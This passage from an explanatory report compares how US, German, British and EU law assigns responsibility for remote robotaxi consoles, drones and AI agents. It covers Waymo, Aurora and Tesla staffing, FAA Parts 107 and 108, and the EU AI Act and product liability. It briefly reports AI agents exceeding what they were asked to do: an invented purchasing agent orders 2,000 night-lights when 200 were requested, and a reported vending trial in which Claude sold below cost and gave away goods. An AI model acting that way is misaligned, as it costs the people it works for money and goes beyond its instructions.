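| Control over the car | Can drive it, stop it in its path and keep it stopped | Can stop it in its path and keep it stopped |

The last row shows that the assistant is more than an adviser. People in both roles must also be able to respond to emergency officials, for instance by immobilizing the car or making it move as directed. A company applying to test driverless cars must send the state photographs of the console's screens and input devices, so officials can see whether it includes a steering wheel.

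Neither new role includes engaging the driving system, and the rules say that a passenger doesn't engage it either. Under the statute, the operator of an empty robotaxi is therefore probably the company or whichever employee engages the system, but the new definitions don't specify which.

The other gap is that a remotely driven car is in neither "autonomous mode", where the system drives, nor "conventional mode", where a person in the driver's seat does. If a remote driver runs a red light, the police notice to the manufacturer doesn't seem to apply, because it covers only violations in autonomous mode. The remote driver might get an ordinary ticket, if a court accepts that someone at a desk is in "actual physical control" of the car. If an assistant gives bad advice and the car runs the light, the notice goes to the manufacturer.

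### Germany's technical supervisor and Britain's licensed operator

In 2021 the German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act again, this time to allow driverless cars in approved areas. Each car needs a "technical supervisor", a human who can switch it off from outside and approve manoeuvres for it. The supervisor does not have to watch the car continuously and does not count as its driver.

Under the German law, if the robotaxi can pass the van only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line, it must first enter a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to decide whether to approve it. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, the car must not carry it out. The car must also enter a minimal risk condition if the radio link fails.

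This amounts to a specification for a remote-assistance console. The supervisor is also more specialized than California's assistant, because the ordinance that followed in 2022 required a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a driving licence. The vehicle's keeper must ensure that somebody performs the role and must carry insurance that covers the supervisor.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a journey without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, an organization responsible for detecting problems during the trip and responding to them. The Act leaves most of the detail to regulations and doesn't specify whether the operator's staff should steer the car remotely or send guidance to its driving system. The authorised self-driving entity has a separate role and is responsible for how the car drives, although one company can hold both roles. If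 a robotaxi ran a red light and then broke down in a busy lane, the entity would be responsible for the traffic violation and the operator for getting the car out of the way.

A German supervisor has a personal reason to want a record of what the car proposed and what data it sent. A British operator has more reason to care about staffing, because its licence depends on handling problems across the whole fleet.

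### Consoles at Waymo, Aurora and Tesla

Waymo says its remote assistants don't watch cars continuously. They respond when a car requests information, and the car can use or reject their advice. In 2024 Waymo said staff could suggest a path or a lane, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars*.

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half are overseas. The overseas assistants hold local driving licences instead of American ones, which the senator's report criticizes. California's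 new rule requires a valid licence but doesn't specify which country must issue it.

None of the seven companies told the senator how often remote staff help their cars, but Waymo's staffing figures show the most help its staff could give. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo gives more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if its assistants were always busy, they could spend an average of only about 1.8 minutes on each. That is too little time for people to be secretly driving most trips, but enough for several quick questions per ride.

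The average also doesn't show the load at the busiest moments. During a large power outage in San Francisco, many robotaxis stood still in the middle of streets, which SlashGear takes as a sign of how much Waymo relies on its internet connection. Even with a perfect connection, staffing would limit how quickly cars get answers. If all 3,000 cars sent a question at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would wait more than 21 minutes.

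Waymo has a separate Event Response Team in the United States for crashes and other emergencies. Some American staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, but Waymo says they have done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

Aurora, which builds driverless trucks, goes further by leaving remote driving out of its design. Interiano (2026) told the senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff can't remotely control a truck's steering, brakes or accelerator. They work 12-hour shifts in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh, where they advise the trucks. Aurora requires these staff to have five years of driving history and a clean record, and restricts personal devices and idle conversation near the consoles. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck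 makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

Recording starts when an Aurora specialist opens the assistance software, and the system links each session to the specialist's user ID. Aurora says it uses the recordings to improve its product, and its safety staff analyse any crash that happens during a session. The recordings could also show whether bad advice or bad driving caused a crash, and the company holds them, as it does a car's own log.

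May Mobility's reply, which the senator's office published with Interiano's, describes a similar arrangement. The company's assistants can suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes when it needs to go beyond its pre-approved behaviour, but they have no access to the steering or brakes.

Tesla is the exception among these companies because its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Tesla presents this as a last resort, according to techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla*. Neither Tesla nor Aurora gave the senator figures for delay, but the omission matters more for Tesla because its staff can drive the cars.

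### Did the legal line shape the design?

The order of events suggests that the law mostly followed the design. Aurora had discussed remote assistance publicly by 2019, and SAE defined it separately from remote driving in 2021. In 2023 an industry consortium published guidance under which a remote assistant cannot perform the driving task. Aurora says it led that effort. California's 2018 definition had allowed one person to do both jobs, so it gave companies little reason to separate them. The state separated them in 2026, using SAE's terms because companies had asked it to.

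Engineers have good reasons to prefer giving a car advice over driving it remotely. Advice still works when it is delayed, and one person can help dozens of cars. Aurora also makes a security argument, that an attacker who broke into the system couldn't steer a truck that doesn't accept remote steering commands.

Liability gives a company little reason to prefer a remote-driving console over a remote-assistance console. A company is generally liable for what its employees do at work, so it pays much the same whether its remote driver, its remote assistant or its software caused the crash. By contrast, its share of the losses may fall if a customer in the driver's seat makes a mistake. Hiring a contractor to do the remote work, which California allows, could also change what the company owes. Criminal liability may fall on the employee rather than the company, as it did on the test driver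 after the Tempe crash.

Since 2026, California's rules have made it easier for companies to advise a car remotely than to drive it remotely. A remote assistant, unlike a remote driver, doesn't need a personal permit or a clean driving record. Companies testing driverless cars must also report each "vehicle immobilization", meaning a car that has stopped in a traffic lane and can't go on until somebody retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. A stop therefore counts as an immobilization if a remote driver moves the car, but not if an assistant's advice gets it going again. These rules came too late to shape existing consoles, but they could discourage a company from adding a steering wheel to one.

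The legal distinction between assisting and driving is also less clear in practice. Every company assured the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his report cites an NTSB investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data, but it is less likely to catch a wrong answer to a question it sent because its software was unsure. The assistant's answer may then determine what the car does, even though California's definition treats the assistant as not driving.

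### Duties that fall on the company

California's rules now focus less on identifying a human operator and more on what the company must be able to do. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance to companies. The officer must confirm that the system was engaged, which is one use for the cabin light the state still requires in driverless test cars. An officer who stops the car leaves the notice with the registration papers or gives it to someone the company sends to the scene.

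The California DMV can respond to a notice by demanding the car's sensor data, video and details of similar incidents. If it finds a safety problem, it can reduce the company's fleet, hours, territory or permitted road types, or require a person in the car. These restrictions can cost a robotaxi company much more than a traffic ticket, and they can also affect other states. In November 2026, Waymo temporarily took its cars off freeways across the United States after a California ban, according to Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026).

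The rules on emergencies affect the console more directly. The 30-second limit for answering first responders applies to both the emergency telephone line and the voice link in the car. Whoever answers must have "situational awareness" of that car, so a call centre that can only take messages wouldn't comply. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that local officials can electronically close an area, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. To meet these deadlines, a company needs live information about each car, a way to redirect many cars together, and enough staff to handle many incidents at once.

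The rules regulate delay more lightly and set no upper limit on it. A company that wants to run driverless cars has to disclose its delays in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is acceptably safe, and describe how it tested its operations at those delays. Companies can ask to keep business information confidential, so the state may see figures that the public doesn't. In March 2026 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he was working on a federal bill to set standards for delay and for the location and qualifications of remote staff.

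Texas also regulates the company, but requires less of it. Under TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, commercial driverless services now need authorization. To get it, a company must acknowledge that its vehicles carry a recording device, comply with federal law, are registered and insured, and can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition after a failure. The company must also file a plan for emergency services. Authorization is free and doesn't expire. A private owner who sends out her own car doesn't need it.

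None of these conditions sets a response time, limits delay or distinguishes a remote driver from an assistant. A company could therefore run either console in Texas. Waymo describes one remote assistance system for its whole fleet, so the two states' different rules don't seem to have produced different consoles. The design may have come before the rules, or Waymo may have built one system to satisfy the stricter state.

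EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the Texas rules to robotaxis that blocked first responders. Yet TxDMV says it is unlikely to take action against an authorization unless a car's operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. If a robotaxi delays a fire engine for ten minutes without putting anyone at risk of serious injury, a slow response at the remote console could put the company in breach of California's rules, but it would probably keep its Texas authorization unchanged.

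## How did drone law separate the pilot from the operator?

American aviation regulations defined "operate" broadly long before drones became common. To operate an aircraft means to use it, cause its use or authorize its use for air navigation, which includes piloting it. If a company sends an employee to photograph a bridge with a drone, both the company and the employee operate the drone. A "person" in these regulations can be a company, so a rule about how a person may operate a drone binds both.

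The breadth is useful because much of what makes a flight safe happens away from the controls. An airline decides who flies, how long they work and when to replace a worn part, and a regulator that could act only against pilots would struggle to influence those decisions. Someone also has to make decisions during the flight, so aviation law gives one individual, the pilot in command, final authority and responsibility for it. Nevada's 2012 rule for self-driving cars similarly treated whoever "causes" the car to engage as the operator, but it had no separate role like the pilot in command.

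### Why the FAA stopped calling the pilot an operator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, at first departed from its own usage of "operator". In February 2015 it proposed rules for commercial drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg) and used the word for the person at the controls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and a pilots' union objected that the word already referred to a business. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, pointed out that an "operator certificate" for individuals would be easy to confuse with the operating certificates that companies need to carry passengers and cargo.

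The FAA agreed. Its 2016 final rule, *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (usually known as Part 107), uses "remote pilot" instead, as Canada, Britain and the UN's aviation agency already did.

The rule also added a role missing from the draft, the "remote pilot in command", who is the one designated person with final authority over the flight. The FAA was responding to the University of North Dakota, which had warned that several crew members, or people at separate sensor stations, might affect a drone's path, and to Kansas State University, which had asked who would be responsible if several people were flying it. The remote pilot in command needs a certificate, which requires a knowledge test but no flying test. The FAA estimated that the certificate would cost about $150.

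A person without a certificate can still handle the controls if the remote pilot in command supervises them directly and can take over immediately. A second, linked controller would make an immediate takeover possible, and if there is only a single controller, standing close enough to grab it might be sufficient.

One commenter asked whether a mobile phone company would be liable if a drone controlled through its network injured someone. The FAA replied that Part 107 applies only to the remote pilot, the drone's owner and people who may be involved in the operation. The FAA gave no opinion on injury claims, so the rule, like most operator definitions for cars, leaves compensation to other law.

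### A command to climb, land or return

Part 107 requires the remote pilot in command to be able to direct the drone well enough to keep the flight within the rules. The FAA lets the pilot do this without a joystick, by commanding the drone to climb, descend, land immediately, fly to a new waypoint, circle or return home.

The bridge drone can therefore follow a programmed route while its autopilot makes all the control inputs. But it must give way if a helicopter approaches, and in 2016 the FAA had too little data to conclude that any drone's sensors could replace the pilot's eyes, so the employee has to see the helicopter and send a command. The National Academies explain in discussing the rule that this is why even a fully preprogrammed flight needs a control link.

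How much a command helps depends on how early the pilot sends it. A drone descending at 3 metres per second from 400 feet (122 metres), the usual limit, needs 41 seconds to land. A helicopter flying at 100 knots covers 2.1 kilometres in that time. Part 107 requires visibility of at least 3 miles (4.8 km), and a pilot who spots the helicopter at that distance has time to land the drone. If the pilot doesn't notice the helicopter until it is 1 kilometre away, the drone will still be more than 60 metres up when it arrives.

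The FAA left most other design choices to manufacturers. It did not require geofencing, which is software that keeps a drone out of certain areas, partly because it had no data showing that the benefits justified the cost. It added that any mandatory geofence would need an override, since the pilot might need to enter an area in an emergency or have air traffic control's permission to do so. It also rejected mandatory flight termination systems and one company's suggestion that drones return home after 15 seconds without a usable link. Instead, the pilot must check the link before takeoff and plan the flight so that losing control of the drone would create no undue hazard.

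The FAA had considered a much stricter interface requirement for the smallest drones. Its draft raised the possibility of letting drones of up to 4.4 pounds fly over people if, among other conditions, the pilot controlled the flight path manually. After objections, the agency agreed that restrictions such as a ban on autonomous flight would significantly impair the use of these drones, and it postponed the question to a later rule.

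Part 107 probably didn't create the override, but it makes leaving it out hard. By 2013, consumer drones such as DJI's Phantom could already return home by themselves, and the FAA listed that command as one way to comply. The FAA can waive many parts of Part 107, including the requirement to keep the drone in sight, but not the requirement that the pilot be able to direct the drone.

### One aircraft per pilot

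Part 107 also prohibits a person from being remote pilot in command of more than one drone at a time. Boeing and others argued that software could already fly groups of drones safely. Amazon said the FAA wrongly assumed that somebody had to control each drone by hand all the time.

The FAA gave two reasons for keeping the limit. A pilot who watches several drones has less attention for each, and if the drones are linked into one system, one that loses its link might destabilize the whole group. The agency added that none of the more than 4,500 comments included data showing the technology was safe. It allowed waivers of the limit and said it would use experience from them to inform later rules.

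A company that may fly only one drone per pilot needs a video feed and controls for that drone. Under the rule, it would need a waiver to use a screen that ranks alerts from 30 drones, so a developer has to invest in such a screen before knowing whether the FAA will let customers use it fully.

Intel got a waiver for its light shows, and in 2017 a single pilot flew 300 of its drones for footage shown at the Super Bowl. Percepto, which makes drones for inspecting industrial sites, later announced a waiver that lets one person oversee 30 drones beyond the line of sight.

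Supervising more drones isn't necessarily harder. Drones in a light show fly one rehearsed programme over an area that the company can clear of people, so a pilot can watch them as a group and stop the show if something goes wrong. Thirty inspection drones may be at 30 sites with different weather and obstacles, and two of them may need help at once.

A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose each drone needs its pilot's help at random, once every two hours on average, and each problem takes 40 seconds to resolve.

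| Drones per pilot | Chance that another drone needs help during those 40 seconds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 30 | 15% |
| 100 | 42% |

The calculation assumes that each drone's problems are independent of the others'. A thunderstorm or a failed radio mast could affect many drones at once, which is close to what worried the FAA in 2016. The pilot then couldn't deal with them one by one, and safety would depend on whether each drone could land or return without help. Remote assistants for robotaxis face the same difficulty, but a stopped car can usually wait for an answer, while a drone has limited battery.

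### Europe's operator and remote pilot

The European Union's drone rules, which have applied since the end of 2020, define the operator and the remote pilot separately. The operator is any person or company that operates, or intends to operate, one or more drones. Operators generally have to register if they fly a drone that weighs at least 250 grams or carries a camera, and they must display their registration number on it. The remote pilot must be a human, who either flies the drone by hand or, if it flies automatically, monitors its course and remains "able to intervene and change the course at any time". A hobbyist is usually both operator and remote pilot.

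EU law makes the ability to intervene part of the definition of a remote pilot, whereas Part 107 imposes it as a duty on someone who already has the role. EU law also defines an "autonomous operation" as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. If the bridge drone follows a programmed route, the flight is automatic as long as the employee can redirect it, but becomes autonomous if the manufacturer removes that control, even if the software and route stay the same. Losing the radio link in flight does not by itself make the operation autonomous, according to guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

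EASA does not allow autonomous drone operations in the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no prior approval. They are possible in the "specific" category, where the operator normally needs an authorization based on a risk assessment. The operator must also make sure that a person or system carries out the tasks a remote pilot would otherwise do.

A company that wants to avoid the authorization process therefore has a reason to keep a working override, much as Uber had a reason in 2016 to stress that a person was supervising its cars. But the European test is easier to apply than the one Uber disputed, because an inspector can check whether a drone responds to a command to change course. A company can also easily pass the test with a command that the pilot is unlikely to use in time. The duty to monitor the course is meant to prevent that, but an inspector can't tell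 from examining the drone whether the pilot fulfills it.

### Remote identification

A police officer who sees a drone over a stadium can't stop it to find out who is flying it. American and European regulators therefore require many drones to broadcast an identity and a location, usually over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so that an ordinary phone nearby can receive them. The American rule, Part 89, dates from 2021. Pilots have had to comply since September 2023, though the FAA delayed full enforcement for another six months.

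| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The drone's serial number or a temporary session number | The operator's registration number and the drone's serial number |
| The drone | Position, altitude and velocity | Position, height, course and speed |
| The person flying it | Position of the control station, or the takeoff point if the drone uses an add-on module | Position of the remote pilot, or the takeoff point if that is unavailable |

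An American broadcast identifies the aircraft. The FAA can match the serial number to a registered owner and share the name with the police, but other people who receive the signal can't look it up. The only information about the pilot is a location. An officer can walk over and talk to the employee if she is standing beside the bridge. But if she is at a remote console in another state, the broadcast gives the console's location, and the company has to say who was using it. A European broadcast includes the operator's registration number, so the authorities can identify the company directly.

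Remote identification affects the hardware more clearly than the definition of a pilot does. A drone with a built-in system needs a transmitter and satellite positioning. It also needs the location of its control station, so the controller or a connected phone normally needs positioning as well. Under Part 89, the drone must test the system before takeoff and report the result to the person at the controls. If the test fails, the drone must not be able to take off. It must also warn that person if the broadcast fails in flight.

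DJI, the largest drone manufacturer, was already transmitting the positions of its drones and their pilots to special police receivers in 2017, so location broadcasting came before the rule. The lock that prevents takeoff is better evidence of legal influence, because it costs money, annoys customers, and most benefits people on the ground who want to know whose drone is overhead.

An owner of an older drone can attach a module instead. The module broadcasts the takeoff point, so it doesn't need to communicate with the controller, but the pilot must keep the drone in sight. This makes older drones cheaper to adapt, but the broadcast won't show where the pilot is if they walk away after takeoff.

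The FAA originally proposed that drones also send their identity over the internet, but it dropped this requirement before the final rule. DroneXL (2025) describes dropping it as a big win for users. As a result, the rule creates no central record of flights. If nobody near the bridge received the signal, investigators can't retrieve it later and depend on whatever the drone or the company stored.

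### Part 108 and the end of the individual pilot certificate

Part 107 still requires a waiver for most flights beyond the pilot's sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would make such flights routine at or below 400 feet for drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds. The agency sent the final version to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that its contents were not public.

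The Part 108 rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) confirmed on 8 December that the deadline had passed with the review unfinished. The final text may therefore differ from the proposal.

According to Nilsson's *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025), the proposal would move responsibility for safety from the remote pilot in command to the company. The company would need a permit for lower-risk flights or an operating certificate, which brings more oversight, for higher-risk ones. It would appoint an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety, compliance and training. Flight coordinators would oversee the drones directly and intervene when necessary.

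Neither job would require a pilot certificate, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Both would involve a government security check, which could include fingerprints and a search for criminal records. If a remote pilot flies recklessly under Part 107, the FAA can revoke the pilot's certificate. A flight coordinator would have no certificate to revoke, so the agency would have to rely more on action against the company's permit.

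The proposal depends on automation that the FAA did not trust in 2016. Drones would automatically detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their positions, and specialized data services could help keep drones apart. Some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast would have to give way to drones, except in certain areas, such as around airports. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that balloon operators, crop-spraying pilots and others considered this unsafe, because a crewed aircraft might not detect the drone and the drone might only partly detect the aircraft. The FAA reopened comments on the question in January 2026. The case for doing without a pilot is weakest around aircraft that don't broadcast, because a human on the spot might see them.

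#### Fewer controls on the console

Part 107 allows a pilot to control a drone manually or through simple commands. The proposed Part 108 favours highly automated drones with simplified interfaces, through which a flight coordinator gives high-level commands. According to DLA Piper, industry groups read this as effectively ruling out direct control. They argued that the proposal would remove a safety backstop and ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots.

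Both sides have a point about manual control. A coordinator watching 20 drones on a map would struggle to take over one of them by hand, through delayed video, seconds before a collision. "Land now" is probably the safer command. But an inspection pilot working a few metres from a bridge may see a cable that isn't on the map and need to move the drone half a metre to the left. If the final rule prohibits manual control, it will shape the interface much more directly than Part 107, which only set a minimum.

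The number of drones per coordinator would depend on the console too. The proposal sets no fixed ratio. Nilsson explains that a company could not assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. The FAA says it would judge plans to fly several drones case by case.

This gives a company a reason to build a better console. In the invented example above, a coordinator with 30 drones faces a 15% chance that a second drone needs help while she is dealing with the first. If clearer alerts cut the time per problem from 40 seconds to 20, she could oversee 59 drones with the same chance of an overlap. If the FAA accepted that argument, the company would save almost half its staffing cost. The company would also have an incentive to test the console on ordinary days, when problems are mostly independent, and to say less about storms, when several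 drones are more likely to need help at once.

#### What the company would record

Part 107 does not require a log of every flight. A remote pilot must report an accident within 10 days if it causes serious injury, loss of consciousness or at least $500 in property damage. Under Part 108, a company would have to record each flight's time, duration, purpose, path and altitude, along with the drone's registration number and the names of the people assigned to the flight. It would also have to keep records of mechanical problems, maintenance and training.

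The FAA would receive reports of events such as unplanned landings, lost control or communications, failures of an automated data service, security breaches that cause a loss of control, and any operation that does more than $500 of damage to property. This reporting resembles the crash-reporting order for cars, but it covers failures that hurt nobody, so the agency could learn of a weak radio link before it causes a crash.

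Investigators could trace a drone to a person even if the console is far away, using the remote identification broadcast to identify the drone, the registration to identify its owner, and the company's records to identify the coordinator. The company's records matter most when it flies hundreds of drones from one building, because the console's location would be the same for all of them.

Knowing who was on duty is less useful for deciding whether that person could have prevented a crash. The records on the FAA's list include the flight path and the coordinator's name, but not the alerts on her screen, the commands she sent or the number of other drones she was handling at the time. The company would decide whether to store those details. If the bridge drone hit a cyclist while its coordinator was dealing with a lost link elsewhere, investigators would need them to tell whether she was careless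 or the company had given her too many drones.

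## Whom do AI laws treat as the operator or deployer of an AI agent?

Drone law divides responsibility between the company that arranges a flight and the person who can redirect the aircraft. An AI agent usually involves more parties. One company trains the model, a second builds a product on it, and a third uses the product, with one of its employees typing the instructions.

Suppose a home-goods shop in Lyon uses a purchasing agent. A laboratory trained the underlying model. A software vendor added tools and a connection to wholesalers' websites, and sells the agent under its own brand. An employee asks the agent for 200 cheap children's night-lights. It orders 2,000, at €4 each, from a seller outside the EU that has no safety documents, so the shop spends €7,200 on lights it didn't want. The shop puts the lights on sale, and one of them overheats, burns a customer's hand and sets fire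 to her bedroom.

The example is invented, but real agents have placed odd orders. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes trials in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending business. In the first, it sold metal cubes below cost. In a later one, at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

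### Three operators under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines "operator" to cover providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. In the example, the laboratory is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the vendor is the provider of the AI system built on it, and the shop is the deployer. All three are operators, so the term doesn't identify which of them was running the agent. The Act's duties mostly depend on the narrower roles.

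A provider launches an AI system or model under its own name, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. A shop employee who uses an agent at work does so under the shop's authority, so she is probably neither a provider nor a deployer.

A private user has no role either, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. The *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, confirm that the Act doesn't affect private use. If a father has the same agent buy one night-light for his daughter, the vendor is still a provider, but there is no deployer. By contrast, Nevada's 2012 car rules made a private owner the operator of the car she sent across town.

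The EU AI Act doesn't define an AI agent. In its guidance *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the view that the existing definitions are sufficient. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had warned that the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions. The definition lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, but not actions such as placing an order. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that an agent still meets every part of the definition,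 since the outputs need only be able to influence "physical or virtual environments". Their reading seems better, because the words "such as" introduce the list of outputs, and placing an order starts with a decision to buy.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. One of its annexes mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes that assessment bodies use to state which types of AI they can assess.

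### How a deployer becomes a provider

Most of the Act's demanding requirements apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, as well as systems for listed uses, which include hiring, education and credit scoring but not buying stock.

Suppose the employee asks the agent to rank applicants for a job. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens and ranks job applicants as high-risk. If the vendor sold the agent only for buying stock, the shop has made it high-risk by changing its purpose, and under Article 25 the shop becomes its provider. The shop would then have the duties of a manufacturer, including technical documentation and a formal assessment before use, as well as the oversight and logging requirements.

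A car owner would need an engineer to turn cruise control into a self-driving system, but an employee who has never heard of Article 25 may be able to make a comparable change to an agent that accepts plain-language instructions by writing one sentence.

A deployer can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or by substantially modifying one. The second test is hard to apply to agents, because an agent that remembers past tasks may start to behave differently without anybody altering it. Nannini and colleagues treat the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification as a specific problem for agents, and conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

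When the shop becomes the provider, the vendor, as the original provider, has to help it comply. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the amended Article 25 requires the vendor to supply technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The amendments also add fines for failing to cooperate. But the duty to help doesn't apply if the vendor has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The shop would then have all the duties of a provider but no right under this article to the information it needs to fulfil them.

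By contrast, draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 treat a general-purpose office agent as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. A disclaimer isn't enough if those materials suggest that the agent could feasibly screen job applicants. On this reading, two shops that use agents to order the same night-lights could have different duties because only one vendor had limited its product's purpose.

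The Act also leaves some doubt about who the first provider is. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that a business can become an agent's provider by building the agent on somebody else's model and launching it under the business's own name. The shop could be both provider and deployer if it had connected the laboratory's model to its stock database itself, but it would surely remain a deployer if it only typed its budget into the vendor's settings page. Many businesses will fall between these two cases. The Commission announced in December 2025 that it would develop guidelines on value-chain responsibilities, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025).

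Gardhouse and colleagues see a deeper problem with this division of roles. The laboratory knows the model best, but it can't foresee every risk that arises once a vendor gives the model tools and access to a shop's accounts. The shop knows its products and customers but little about the model. In the example, the shop could have told the vendor that night-lights need safety documents, and the vendor could have told the shop that the agent didn't check for them.

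### Which EU duties apply, and when

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

| Date | What starts to apply | Whom it binds in the night-light example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duty to support staff's AI literacy | Vendor and shop |
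| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Laboratory |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | Vendor, if the agent is meant to contact people |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | Nobody, if the agent is sold only for buying stock |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Nobody |

For now, the shop's main duty under the Act is to support the employee's understanding of AI. The Act originally required deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy as far as they could. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so the shop must only take "measures to support" AI literacy and doesn't have to guarantee any particular level.

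The August 2026 duty could matter if the agent writes to a wholesaler's sales staff. The law firm Stephenson Harwood reports that agents are among the examples of interactive AI covered by Article 50(1), which binds providers. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain what these duties cover. A notice that the buyer is an AI system might have led a salesperson to question the order, but it wouldn't by itself have reduced it.

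A vendor that has lawfully put an agent on the market before the high-risk rules apply can keep supplying the same type and model without complying, until it significantly changes the design. This exemption suits machines that stay the same for years, but an agent's vendor may replace the underlying AI model every few months. The exemption could last a decade or a few weeks, depending on whether such a replacement counts as a significant change in design.

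Which authority supervises an agent's provider also depends on who developed the underlying general-purpose model. If the provider or another company in its group did, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over the provider, with some exceptions. If the laboratory had sold the purchasing agent directly, the AI Office would normally supervise the laboratory. An independent vendor built the agent, so a national authority supervises the vendor instead. The shop answers to a national authority in either case.

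### The EU's new rules on defective products

The AI Act gives the burned customer no claim for compensation. She can instead seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that didn't mention software. Member states have to write the new rules into their own law, so details of court procedure will still vary.

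The directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It expressly counts software as a product, including AI software that customers use over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The purchasing agent is therefore a product, and the vendor is its manufacturer. The laboratory probably counts as the manufacturer of a component, which would make it liable if that component made the whole product defective.

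Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product into circulation. The new directive removes this defence for software and updates that remain within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it supplies updates, can supply them, or authorises someone else to supply them. Suppose the agent checked safety documents when the shop bought it, but stopped after the laboratory updated the model six months later. If the vendor had agreed to receive such updates, it couldn't defend itself by showing that the agent worked properly when it was sold.

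A claimant ordinarily has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

This helps less if the vendor never recorded why the agent chose that seller and so has nothing to disclose. For such cases, the directive also requires a court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs needed a forensic expert to recover the car's data. A European claimant who couldn't recover such data might still win under the directive.

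The customer may not need any of this, because the night-light is a product too. Its manufacturer is outside the EU, so the directive makes the shop liable as the importer that brought the lights onto the EU market, whether a person or an agent chose the seller. A claim against the agent's vendor would be harder, because a court would have to decide that the agent was defective for buying unsafe goods, and that this caused the fire even though the shop could have inspected the lights before selling them.

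The shop can't use the directive to recover its €7,200, because only natural persons can claim under it. They can claim only for injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exclusions for property and data used professionally. The shop would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which may well limit what the vendor owes.

### Colorado's deployer

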